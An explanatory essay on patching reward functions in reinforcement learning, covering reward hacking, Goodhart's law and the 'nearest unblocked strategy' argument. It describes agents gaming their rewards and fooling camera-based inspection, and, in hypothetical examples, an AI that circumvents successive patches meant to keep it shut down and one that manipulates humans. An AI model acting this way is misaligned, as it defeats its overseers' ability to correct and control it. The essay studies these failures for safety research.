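# Patching rewards after observed failures: when a designer's fixes select for behavior that only looks right

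## What a reward patch is and how the patching loop runs

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number. Over thousands or millions of attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the agent's behavior to increase the total of these numbers. The reward function is the rule that produces each number. A person usually writes it, and the first version often contains mistakes, which the designer discovers when the trained agent does something unwanted. The designer then edits the rule and trains the agent again. Each such edit is a reward patch. In a survey reported in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), most of the practitioners had arrived at their latest reward function by this kind of trial and error.

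The trained agent's way of choosing actions is its policy: for each situation, a probability for every action open to it. Training searches for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because training works on the sum, a small reward that the agent can collect at every step may outweigh a large one that it can collect only once.

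The reward function is easy to confuse with the true objective and the task metric. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of systems that write and revise rewards automatically, includes an example with a robot arm and a cube. The true objective is what the designer wants, which is for the arm to pick up the cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. The task metric is a measured score of success, here the share of test episodes with a full two-second hold, so eight successes in ten give 0.8. The reward function adds up points for reaching the cube, lifting it and keeping it up. The metric can fail to match either the true objective or the reward function. For example, an arm that jerks throughout the hold still counts as a success on the metric, though few designers would want that behavior.

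Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns reward while failing the true objective. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind post that collects such cases, describes an agent steering a boat in a racing game. The agent received points for hitting green blocks along the track, and it learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) traces many such cases to designers misjudging how small rewards accumulate.

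### Why designers do not simply reward success

Giving a reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else would avoid all this, but an untrained agent may never succeed. Every attempt then scores 0, and the training algorithm can't distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, had this problem when training a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The agent controlled nine joints, including those in the arm's three fingers, and had 7.5 seconds per attempt. Random movement almost never stacks the bricks, and an agent rewarded only for success learned nothing on the full task. The researchers therefore wrote a denser reward that gave 0.125 for bringing the fingers close to the first brick, 0.25 for lifting it at least 3 cm off the table, and 1 for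 stacking it. With the lifting and stacking rewards alone, the agent slowly learned to grasp. Adding the reaching reward made it learn to grasp sooner, but it learned to stack only after the researchers added terms that rose smoothly as the fingers neared the brick and as the brick neared its destination.

The common name for this practice is reward shaping. Each added term is the designer's guess that some intermediate step leads to success, and the agent earns the points whether or not the guess is right. Krakovna and colleagues mention one well-understood case in which shaping is safe, the "potential-based" reward, which does not change which policy is best. The designer assigns every state $s$ a value $\Phi(s)$, and a move from $s$ to $s'$ earns $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. Without discounting, these rewards sum to zero around any loop, so an agent gains nothing from them by circling.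 The rewards for the boat's green blocks were not potential-based, and the boat could earn points by circling.

Few designers take the precaution. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and found shaping in at least 13. One of those rewards penalized changing lanes, which sounds sensible but also discourages the car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. They also point out that shaping can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach, so the designer sees an improvement without noticing the loss.

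Popov and colleagues found that they could replace their dense reward with a plain success signal if they started attempts at random points along the path of an agent that could already do the task. A designer who has neither such an agent nor a capable human demonstrator will usually go back to shaping the reward and fixing the failures that shaping causes.

### One turn of the loop with a Lego brick

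The same stacking project gives a simple example of a reward that needs fixing. In the version that Krakovna and colleagues describe, the designer wanted a red brick on top of a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face while the arm was not touching it. The designer presumably reasoned that if nothing is holding the brick and its underside is well off the table, it must be resting on the blue brick, the only other object around.

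The agent flipped the red brick over. This put the brick's bottom face on top, at about one brick's height, which is roughly where the face would have been after a proper stack. Flipping is far easier than grasping, lifting and aligning, and it earned the reward. Popov and colleagues explain that the reward for grasping used the wrong reference point on the brick.

A designer who looked only at the reward during training would see it climb, just as it would if the agent were learning to stack. But a count of finished stacks would stay at zero, and a few seconds of video would show the arm tipping the brick onto its back and making no attempt to stack it.

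A plausible patch, given here as a hypothetical example, would count height only while the brick's top face is above its bottom face. Flipping the brick would then earn nothing. The designer would retrain the agent with the new reward and check its behavior again. Popov and colleagues report two further failures that occurred in the actual project while they were designing the reward. In one, the agent learned a grip that made stacking impossible. In the other, it held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

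### The stages

The patching loop repeats this cycle until the behavior looks right. Its stages are the same whether the designer is a person or, as in much recent work, a language model.

1. **Propose.** The designer writes a reward function. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, handed the job to the language model GPT-4, which wrote 16 candidates at a time from a description of the task and the simulator's source code.
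2. **Train.** An algorithm produces a policy under the proposed reward. This is the expensive stage: in the comparison that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports, a typical search trained 40 policies, most of them for a million steps each.
3. **Inspect.** The designer looks at videos, scores, transcripts or test results and decides whether the behavior is acceptable. Knox and colleagues found no documented procedure for this. By their account it often comes down to judging the trained policies subjectively and thinking about how the reward might be causing whatever looks wrong.
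4. **Patch.** If something does look wrong, the designer edits the reward and returns to training. Booth and colleagues watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning do this for an hour each on a simple grid game. They tried 4.1 different reward functions on average, and half of them named a specific error aloud before making at least one of their edits.
5. **Stop.** The designer keeps a reward function and the policy that it produced.

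Some patching loops end when the time or the budget runs out, rather than when someone declares the behavior good. Booth's participants had to submit their best attempt five minutes before the hour was up. Ma and colleagues ran their system for five rounds. *ROOT* (2026), a later system in which a video model describes what each trained robot did, spends a fixed budget of experiments and then keeps the policy whose description best matches the request. This difference matters less than it seems to for the argument over patching, because the loop still produces the candidate that looked best to the person or model inspecting it. Other loops have no set end, such as the one He and Dragan (2021) describe in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, where engineers keep revising a self-driving car's reward after release, each time the car meets a road layout that nobody had foreseen.

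### Three kinds of patch

Any edit to a reward function amounts to adding a correction. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write it as

$$r_{\text{new}}(s,a,s') = r_{\text{old}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s'),$$

where $s$ is the situation before an action $a$, $s'$ is the situation after it, and $g$ is the patch. What differs from one kind of patch to another is how much of the agent's possible behavior $g$ touches.

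A penalty on a named behavior is negative on the offending moves and zero everywhere else, like the condition that cancels the reward for an upside-down brick. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues built an automatic repair method that leans toward patches of this sort. When a person prefers one attempt to another but the old reward ranks them the other way round, the method could raise the score of the preferred attempt or lower the score of the other. It favors lowering, on the theory that most errors in faulty rewards are scores that are too high.

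A penalty can still fail to discourage the behavior it is named for. One of the example edits that Ma and colleagues print adds an "angular velocity penalty" for a robot hand that turns an object. As printed, the code applies no penalty up to a speed of 0.5. Above that, it subtracts $0.2\,e^{-5(v-0.5)}$, where $v$ is the speed, so the penalty shrinks as the object spins faster. The agent loses about 0.2 points per step when the object turns just above the limit, but only about 0.001 when it turns at 1.5.

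Reweighting changes the balance between existing terms. Most hand-written rewards are weighted sums, $r = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots$, and the designer adjusts the weights $w$. For the agent that would not let go of its brick, a designer might raise the reward for stacking, or cut the one for grasping, until letting go is worth the brief loss of reward. Changing a weight alters the reward in every situation where its term is not zero, including many that the designer had no complaint about. Automated designers also seem to end up reweighting. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* attributes the diminishing returns of later rounds to language models that mostly tune coefficients and seldom change the structure.

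In a redesign from scratch, the designer discards the old terms and starts from a new idea of what to measure. For the Lego task, that could mean dropping height altogether and rewarding the agent when the red brick is the right way up and its bottom face is aligned with the top of the blue one, which is close to the fuller specification that Krakovna and colleagues suggest. *RF-Agent* (2026), another automated system, prompts the language model for a reward whose structure differs from those of earlier attempts. A redesign may remove a fault that reweighting could not, but it also loses the earlier fixes unless the designer carries them over.

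### What inspection shows

All three kinds of patch respond to something the designer noticed, so they depend heavily on what the designer can observe. A human designer typically watches some videos of the trained agent and reads a few curves. Automated designers get similar information as text. Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 the task metric and the value of each reward term at intervals during training, and *RF-Agent* also supplies success rates and episode lengths. The breakdown by term is useful because a single score does not show which part of the reward is responsible for the result.

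Video leaves out much of what matters, including contact force. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a simulated care robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. In other clips from the same project, the camera angle hid the outcome being judged, and the judge model scored the clips anyway. An agent can also learn to exploit the camera angle. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent trained on human feedback to grasp an object, which instead hovered its hand between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be holding the object.

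He and Dragan describe a loop in which the designer writes a reward that works in a starting set of environments. When the reward fails in a new environment, the designer adds that environment to the set and revises the reward to suit the larger set, repeating the process after each new failure. At every stage, the reward fits the environments collected so far, but there are others in which nobody has run the agent. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) consider it inevitable that agents will encounter such environments.

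A less obvious gap is that inspection covers only the policy that a particular training algorithm found, while the reward function may permit many others. Krakovna and colleagues note that a strong algorithm can discover an intricate way to exploit a small error that a weaker algorithm would never have found. A reward can therefore look sound as long as the agent trained on it is mediocre.

Suppose a designer has made ten patches and can find nothing more to object to. The patches may have removed every fault. Or they may have removed only the faults that showed on video, while each retraining gave the agent another chance to settle on a fault that doesn't show. The video looks clean in both cases, so running out of things to patch doesn't tell the designer whether any faults remain.

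## The view that repeated patching selects for behavior that only looks right

People who distrust the patching loop expect it to leave hidden faults because the designer, like the training algorithm, is running a search. A search that relies on inspection finds behavior that passes inspection. That behavior may be good, or it may be a hidden exploit, which earns reward and passes inspection but fails the true objective.

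### The designer as a second optimizer

The formal starting point comes from cognitive science. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked why animals find some things rewarding, and answered with one process inside another. Evolution selects reward functions by how fit they make the animals that have them. Each animal then spends its life learning to collect the reward that evolution gave it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* applies the idea to engineering and writes it as the reward design problem:

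$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[F(\mathcal{A}(R))\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions the designer could write, $\mathcal{A}$ is the training procedure, which turns a reward function $R$ into a policy, and $F$ is the designer's measure of success. The expectation averages over randomness in training and, in the original definition, over a range of environments. The formula contains two nested optimizers. The training procedure adjusts a policy to collect reward, and the designer adjusts the reward function to raise $F$.

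An experiment by Singh and colleagues shows why the reward and the measure of success need to be separate. Their simulated agent lived on a 36-square grid with food in one corner and water in another. The measure of success, $F$, was the number of time steps on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking did not add to $F$, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, and the best one penalized thirst. It produced a higher $F$ than any reward based only on hunger. The penalty worked only within a narrow range, and when a reward made drinking too attractive, the agent avoided thirst but ate less.

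So a designer can't judge a reward function just by checking whether it resembles the goal. Someone has to train an agent on it and measure how well the agent does. Singh and colleagues could do this exactly, because their simulator counted the steps. A designer who wants a robot to scratch a patient's arm gently has no such counter, and has to rely on whatever inspection shows. If $V$ stands for that, and $F$ for the true objective, the patching loop is really searching for

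$$\hat{R} \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[V(\mathcal{A}(R))\right].$$

This substitution is easy to overlook. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* uses $F$ for a benchmark's score. It classifies methods that select rewards by that score as supervised, and methods that rely on a video model's rating as unsupervised. But a benchmark score is only a task metric, so for this argument both kinds of method maximize a $V$.

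*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, an essay on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, calls the expected result "Iterate Until We Don't See Any Problems." Its argument can be restated in terms of rewards and patches.

1. The designer wants a policy with a high $F$ but can only observe $V$.
2. Among the policies tried, the designer keeps the one with the highest $V$.
3. $V$ differs from $F$ by an error, and the error varies from policy to policy. Some policies look better than they are.
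4. The policy with the highest $V$ will therefore tend to have a flattering error as well as a high $F$.
5. The designer patches only the faults that lower $V$, so a fault that doesn't show never prompts a patch.
6. The loop therefore tends to end at a policy that looks better than it is, and a longer search tends to widen the gap.

The essay supports premise 3 by observing that people often overlook problems, and that some of these oversights are systematic. A search can find behavior that falls in those blind spots even when the agent is too simple to know that anyone is watching.

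### Ten candidate rewards

Suppose a designer writes ten reward functions, trains a policy on each and keeps the one that looks best. Each candidate has a true quality $T$ and an inspection error $E$, and the designer sees $V = T + E$. Let $T$ and $E$ be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A designer who picked a candidate at random would get an expected quality of 0.

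The largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.54. $V$ is the sum of two such variables, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$, and the winner's $V$ averages $1.54 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 2.18$. Since $T$ and $E$ vary by the same amount, each contributes half of that on average, so the winner's true quality averages about 1.09, half of what it appears to be.

Better inspection narrows the gap. If the error has a variance of 1/4, the standard deviation of $V$ is $\sqrt{1.25}$ and the winner's $V$ is about 1.72. $T$ now accounts for $1/(1 + 1/4) = 4/5$ of the variance and the same share of the winning score, so the winner's $T$ is about 1.38. With perfect inspection, both would be about 1.54.

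The same calculation works for other numbers of candidates:

| Rewards tried | Looks (error variance 1) | Is | Looks (error variance 1/4) | Is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.15 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.72 | 1.38 |
| 80 | 3.43 | 1.72 | 2.71 | 2.17 |

Four is about the number of rewards that Booth's participants tried in an hour, and 80 is five rounds of 16, as in Eureka. In every row, selection gives the designer a better policy than a random pick would, but it also makes the improvement look larger than it is. This overstatement grows as the designer tries more rewards.

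A designer who knew how accurate the inspection was could correct for this. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls this the easiest version of the problem to beat and gives the solution as "just use Bayes!" In the example, that means halving the winner's score. The correction can change which candidate wins only if inspection is less accurate for some candidates than for others, as when some behavior is harder to inspect. A candidate that scores 1.5 under the more accurate inspection has an expected quality of 1.2, while one that scores 2.18 under the less accurate inspection has an expected quality of 1.09, so a designer who keeps the highest score picks the candidate with the lower expected quality.

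### Goodhart's law and the shape of the error

The winner's overstated score is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. The usual wording came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the phenomenon into four kinds.

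The ten-candidate example is regressional Goodhart, in which selecting on an inexact measure also selects for the measure's noise. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable. In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches cases so unusual that the relation between measure and goal no longer holds. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. A robot's force sensor with a maximum reading would have the same problem, since every policy that pressed harder than the maximum would produce the same reading.

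Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a model that scores answers may learn to favor length, and selecting on its scores will then produce longer answers that are no better. Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals, as in the story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. The robot hand that hovered between the camera and the object resembles this case, because training raised the rating in a way the raters had not considered.

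When the error is independent normal noise, selecting from more candidates keeps helping, but it can stop helping if the error is occasionally extreme. Suppose inspection is perfect for 999 candidates in 1,000, and for the remaining one a broken metric adds between 100 and 1,000 points. With ten candidates, probably none will have the fault, and the winner's quality averages about 1.52. With 10,000 candidates, about ten will have the fault, and the one with the largest bonus will almost certainly win. The bonus is unrelated to quality, so the winner's expected quality is close to 0, which is no better than picking a candidate at random.

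*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this for errors that are independent of quality. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If the error's tail is also sufficiently heavier than that of quality, making selection stricter eventually brings the expected quality of the selected candidates back down to the average of all candidates. With sufficiently light tails, as in a normal distribution, expected quality rises without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit.

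Selection can backfire well before it becomes extreme. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, offer a rough guide to how selective one can safely be when errors follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. If the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, keeping less than about the top 49% may be counterproductive. By the same guide, keeping the top tenth would require a correlation of about 0.995. In the ten-candidate example, the measure's correlation with the goal was only 0.71 when the error was larger and 0.89 when it was smaller, but selection still helped because the errors were normally distributed.

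For selection to leave the designer with something worse than a random pick, the error has to depend on quality. Hidden exploits are exactly this case, because the bad policies are the ones that look better than they are. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out what happens when the two are normal but related. If quality has variance $a$, the error has variance $b$, and their covariance is $c$, then quality makes up the following share of a high score:

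$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}.$$

With $c = 0$ this gives the 1/2 and 4/5 used above. They state the result for cases where quality varies more than the error, but for normal variables the same share follows from ordinary regression without that condition. Suppose $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, so that the worse a policy is, the more inspection tends to overstate its quality. The share is now $-1/4$. $V$ has a variance of 2, as it did when quality and error were independent and standard normal, so the best of ten again scores about 2.18, but its expected quality is about $-0.54$. A designer who saw only the scores could not distinguish this case from the earlier one, in which the winner's expected quality was about 1.09.

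Heavy tails make a relation between error and quality more damaging. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the error tends to be largest where quality is lowest, and quality falls to its minimum as the score rises.

It is unclear how often real errors look like this. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, neural networks that score a language model's answers, and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. But their reassuring result for light tails also requires errors to be independent of quality, and they think the errors probably are not. The errors of a person watching a robot on video may also be distributed quite differently from those of a neural network scoring text.

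### How a sequence of patches differs from ten draws

A designer who patches makes each reward by editing the previous one, so the new policy may inherit the old reward's faults. If the camera never shows how hard a robot presses, ten successive policies may all press too hard, and comparing them on video won't reveal it. Related candidates also differ less from one another than independent ones do, so the designer has less random variation, good or bad, to select from.

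The ten-candidate example leaves out one advantage of patching, which is that the designer also learns from earlier failures. The ten draws are independent, but a patch responds to a diagnosis, and a correct diagnosis can make later candidates better on average.

But errors can accumulate too. Suppose that each patch raises $V$ by 1 point. Some patches fix a fault, which raises $T$ by 1. Others only hide the fault, which leaves $T$ unchanged and raises $E$ by 1. The designer sees the same improvement and accepts both. If the two kinds are equally common, ten patches raise $V$ by 10 and $T$ by 5, which leaves a gap of 5. In the table, even 80 independent draws produced a gap of only about 1.7. The points are arbitrary, so comparing the exact sizes means little, but the gaps grow differently. When the designer picks the luckiest of many draws, each extra draw adds less to the gap, while every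 patch that hides a fault adds a full point.

Many designers stop at the first policy that passes instead of comparing a fixed number of policies. How much they should trust that policy depends on how often bad policies pass.

### Real fixes and lost signals

The strongest statements of this worry are about patches that hide faults. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* compares the situation to a software company whose executive pays developers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some bugs, but they also stop their programs from reporting errors. The dashboard then shows fewer errors while the software fails silently, and customers are no better off. According to the essay, selection alone can cause this, even if nobody hides anything on purpose.

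The essay mainly criticizes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge an AI system's outputs and training rewards the system for outputs they would approve of. It calls the method "uniquely terrible" among proposals for making AI safe, arguing that it makes the remaining problems harder to see and so removes the evidence people would need to correct them. Arbital's *Context disaster*, an article from a wiki that covers AI alignment, extends the concern to systems that become more capable after testing. Choosing whatever scores highest on an imperfect measure favors the options that the measure overrates most, and this gets worse as the system gains more options. The article warns that a patch may appear to work during development while leaving the underlying tendency in place.

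*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* contains a milder version of this view. It warns against accepting an automated change as an improvement just because it satisfies an evaluator with flawed inputs or judgment. The researchers had found mistakes in their own task descriptions and in the camera views their judge model relied on.

A commenter on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, an essay about handing safety work over to AI systems, objected to the suggestion that developers could keep improving their detection tools whenever a model learned to game them. The commenter argued that developers would mostly be unable to tell whether they had made progress or had trained away their signal. The same discussion includes the claim that training away the signal is much easier than training away scheming, which is when an AI system hides its real aims from its developers.

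A clean video is equally likely whether a patch removed a fault or only hid it, so the video can't help the designer tell which happened. The chance that the fault is gone therefore depends on how often patches that make a fault disappear from view actually remove it. If nine in ten such patches merely hide the fault, the chance that it is gone after a clean video is 10%.

Those odds surely vary by task. In the Lego project, a count of finished stacks would probably expose a policy that never stacked the bricks. A language model that conceals its aims may leave far less measurable evidence. The claim that hiding is much easier than fixing was about scheming, and it doesn't apply to every patched reward.

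One commenter on *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* objects that it treats iteration as either working or failing, when human feedback partly fixes problems and partly hides them. The ten-candidate example supports the objection for ordinary noise, since selection both raises quality and overstates it. The essay's author replied that relying on iteration will almost certainly fail for AI with human-level general abilities. That claim is much stronger than the six premises support, and it rests on further arguments, including that people don't yet know what they want such systems to do and can't discover it by trial and error.

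### What the argument needs

Inspection errors, however large, distort the choice only if they vary across candidates. Suppose the videos make every policy look one point better than it is. The designer will be too optimistic by one point but will still pick the best of the ten, with an expected quality of 1.54. An error that is the same for every candidate may still hide a serious fault that they all share. The designer then has a poor set of candidates and doesn't know it, which is a different problem from selecting a policy because it looks better than it is.

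Varying errors alone don't establish that patching selects for behavior that *only* looks right. With independent normal errors, the candidate that looks best is still the best one to choose. The stronger claim requires extreme errors combined with a long search, errors that favor bad policies, or a large share of patches that hide faults. Any of these may hold for a particular task, but the designer's use of $V$ in place of $F$ doesn't guarantee them.

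How strongly behavior is selected to pass inspection also matters. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's judgments shape the reward, so the training algorithm optimizes directly for whatever they approve of. In a patching loop with a hand-written reward, the algorithm never receives $V$. Only the designer selects on it, perhaps a few times in an afternoon. The hovering hand came from training on human feedback, so it is weaker evidence about hand-written rewards than it first appears. But the difference shrinks as patches accumulate, because each patch adds to the reward function something that inspection caught, and the training algorithm then optimizes against a closer copy of the designer's checks.

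The argument doesn't determine how large the error is. The example arbitrarily gave it the same variance as quality. If the variance were 1/100, the best-looking of ten would have an apparent quality of about 1.55 and a true quality of about 1.53, a difference hardly anyone would worry about. Measuring the error for a given task requires scoring the same policies twice, once with the designer's own inspection and once with a measure much closer to the true objective.

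## The view that each patch leads to the nearest permitted substitute

Selection by appearance explains why a designer might keep a policy with a hidden fault, but not what kind of policy is likely to follow a patch. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, argues in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* that the new policy will often resemble the one the designer just penalized. Whatever made the old behavior score well is still in the reward function, so a slightly different behavior, the nearest unblocked strategy, may score well for the same reason without triggering the penalty.

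Suppose a delivery robot earns more reward the faster it moves, and its designer wants it to stay below 1 meter per second near people. The designer sees it moving at 3 and penalizes speeds above 2. After retraining, the robot moves at 2, because reward still rises with speed up to that limit. Penalizing speeds above 1 would solve this problem, since speed is the only quantity to limit. Yudkowsky's argument, however, is about tasks where nobody can list all the quantities that matter.

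### The happiness example

Yudkowsky imagines programmers who build an AI to maximize human happiness. At first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. With more computing power, it works out that heroin would produce more happiness, and starts planning to administer it. The programmers notice in time and add a 100-point penalty for giving heroin to humans.

The AI becomes slightly smarter and turns to cocaine. The programmers penalize every drug on the current list of prohibited substances, and the AI plans research into a drug that isn't listed. They then broaden the penalty to cover the AI forcibly giving anyone any psychoactive drug, and the AI plans to build a separate machine to do it. When they extend the penalty to machines, the AI plans to pay humans, and when they extend it to humans, the AI plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take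 heroin voluntarily. After they penalize persuasion, the AI goes back to taking out the garbage, and all seems well. But it keeps getting smarter until nobody can edit it against its will, and then it discovers that it could alter human brains to produce large amounts of their own opiates.

The pattern can be written as a sequence. Let $U_i$ be the AI's utility function in round $i$, which scores outcomes and plays the part of a reward function here. Let $\Pi_i$ be the set of policies the AI is able to consider, and $P_i$ the penalty that the programmers add:

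$$
\begin{aligned}
X_i &= \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_i} U_i(\pi) && \text{(the programmers object)}\\
U_{i+1} &= U_i + P_i && \text{(they patch)}\\
X_i^* &= \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_i} U_{i+1}(\pi) && \text{(the result looks acceptable)}\\
X_{i+1} &= \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_{i+1}} U_{i+1}(\pi) && \text{(a close relative of } X_i \text{ appears)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The programmers judge their patch by $X_i^*$, the best policy in the old set, and by that test the patch works. The problem appears when the set grows to $\Pi_{i+1}$, as it could in an ordinary patching loop through longer training or a larger neural network.

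Yudkowsky notes that people sometimes behave like this too. After a government outlaws a profitable practice, businesses often adopt one that barely complies with the letter of the law, although he concedes that people are a poor analogy for algorithms. An early software example is Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat used to design fleets for a naval war game. The rules required each player to hold some ships back as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders, so that damaged ships at the front could trade places with fresh ones. The organizers changed the rules to make trading places slower. By Lenat's account, the changes created more loopholes than they closed. In one of them, a damaged ship sank itself to keep the rest of the fleet agile, which also got it out of the way, as trading places had.

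### Three preconditions

The argument applies only under certain conditions, and Arbital lists three. One is that the search still uses the criterion that favored the blocked option. The standard example is an agent that picks actions for their consequences. If heroin leads to the goal and a penalty blocks heroin, the agent will consider other things that lead to the goal.

The domain must also be rich, meaning that it has too many neighboring options for anyone to be sure of having described them all. Tic-tac-toe isn't rich, because a designer who penalizes playing in the center can check the other eight squares and confirm that none of them works almost like the center. Nobody can check every chemical and trick that might substitute for heroin.

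Finally, the agent must lack an exact specification of what is valuable. A chess program can have an exact definition of a win, even though chess has far too many positions to list, so its designers don't need an endless series of patches to define winning. They may still have to patch a program that plays badly. Yudkowsky imagines an early program that keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for strange reasons. If its designers forbid that, it may throw the queen onto the left edge for the same reasons.

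Many simulated tasks are more like chess than human happiness, because their goals can be defined exactly. In the Lego project, the designers could define a finished stack in coordinates, so they had an exact target for their patches. Yudkowsky's argument is much stronger for a robot that should scratch a patient's arm comfortably, because that goal has no such definition.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, commented on the article that people were unlikely to build a system that maximizes something while ad hoc penalties rule out the bad solutions, because that "looks totally doomed." He took the argument as a reason to reject the whole design, and expected reasonable people to be working on others. Yudkowsky replied that they probably disagreed about whether advanced agents will search a rich space for whatever scores highest, which he thought they would. Christiano's alternative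 was an "approval agent," which takes the actions it expects a human overseer to approve of. Yudkowsky bet that this would also involve such a search once someone worked out the details.

Christiano's prediction about how people would build sophisticated AI now looks less certain. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) train a language model to maximize a score minus half a point for each listed fault in its output, and the list grows during training. The score comes from a model of human preferences, so it isn't the kind of explicitly defined goal Christiano had in mind. But the penalties are ad hoc in his sense, because another language model writes each one after seeing the fault.

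### Patch resistance

Arbital's *Patch resistance* names a class of problems that tend to reappear elsewhere after a simple fix. Calling a problem patch-resistant warns against naive solutions but doesn't imply that the problem is unsolvable. The article traces most alleged cases to one of two causes.

In some cases, the bad behavior is useful for almost any goal. Suppose programmers write a shutdown function into an AI that can modify itself. The AI deletes the function, because it can achieve more of its goal by continuing to run. The programmers subtract a million points for deleting or blocking the function, so the AI adds code that restarts it after the shutdown. They penalize running after a shutdown, and the AI builds a separate program to pursue its goal while it is technically off. Each patch blocks one way to keep pursuing the goal but doesn't reduce the advantage of continuing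 to pursue it.

Other cases arise because the programmers want something complicated but try only simple descriptions of it. An AI that maximizes smiles proposes to pin people's lips into position. If the programmers redefine the goal as the brain states that usually produce smiles, it proposes heroin, and if they exclude artificial drugs, it proposes genetic changes that raise the body's own opiates. These programmers go beyond adding penalties and replace the goal with a better one, which would count as a redesign in an ordinary patching loop, but something they don't want still maximizes the new goal.

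Yudkowsky compares this to a problem from the history of AI. Burglars and earthquakes both set off burglar alarms, so an alarm suggests a burglar unless there has just been an earthquake. Researchers who tried to express such reasoning in formal logic needed one special case after another, until causal models captured it compactly. The comparison supports his warning about special cases, but it also shows that a series of failed patches can end when someone finds the right structure. Yudkowsky doubts that human values have such a structure, because he thinks they consist of many independent parts and getting one right doesn't fix the others.

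Stuart Armstrong, who also works on AI safety, proposed having the agent do some of the generalizing from its designer's patches. In his example, a cleaning robot in a hurry knocks over a white vase. Its designer tells it not to break white vases, and it breaks a blue one, then a red one. Armstrong suggested giving the robot all these patches as examples and having it learn what they have in common, so that it stops breaking vases of any color. He hoped that a varied enough set of patches would let an AI infer restrictions very different from any of them, such as a rule against imprisoning small children.

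The vases are a favorable case because "don't break vases" is a simpler rule than a list of colors, and a learner biased toward simple rules will probably find it. Sometimes the unwanted rule is simpler. If a person rewards an AI by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be much simpler than any description of what the person approves of, and fit the examples just as well. Armstrong himself asked whether an AI could learn from patches without just learning to manipulate the human.

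Yudkowsky is pessimistic about learning from examples. The single word "poisonous" refers to a set of molecules with a very complicated boundary, and he expects the boundary of "low-value" to be at least as complicated. A modest set of labeled examples would not show where much of that boundary lies. In a related experiment, Baldo and colleagues retrained their score after adding about 15,000 comparisons to its training data that favored answers without the known faults. The language model still learned to exploit the retrained score, mostly in different ways.

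### When a patch stops working

Arbital uses the term "context disaster" for an AI that is beneficial during development and harmful after it becomes more capable. One form of it follows directly from the sequence of $U_i$ and $\Pi_i$ above. Let $F$ be the true objective again, with 0 as its value if nobody had run the AI at all. Let $\Pi_1$ be the policies the AI can consider during development and $\Pi_2$ the larger set it can consider later. The disaster occurs when

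$$\mathbb{E}[F \mid \pi_1] > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}[F \mid \pi_2] < 0, \qquad \text{where } \pi_k = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_k} \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi].$$

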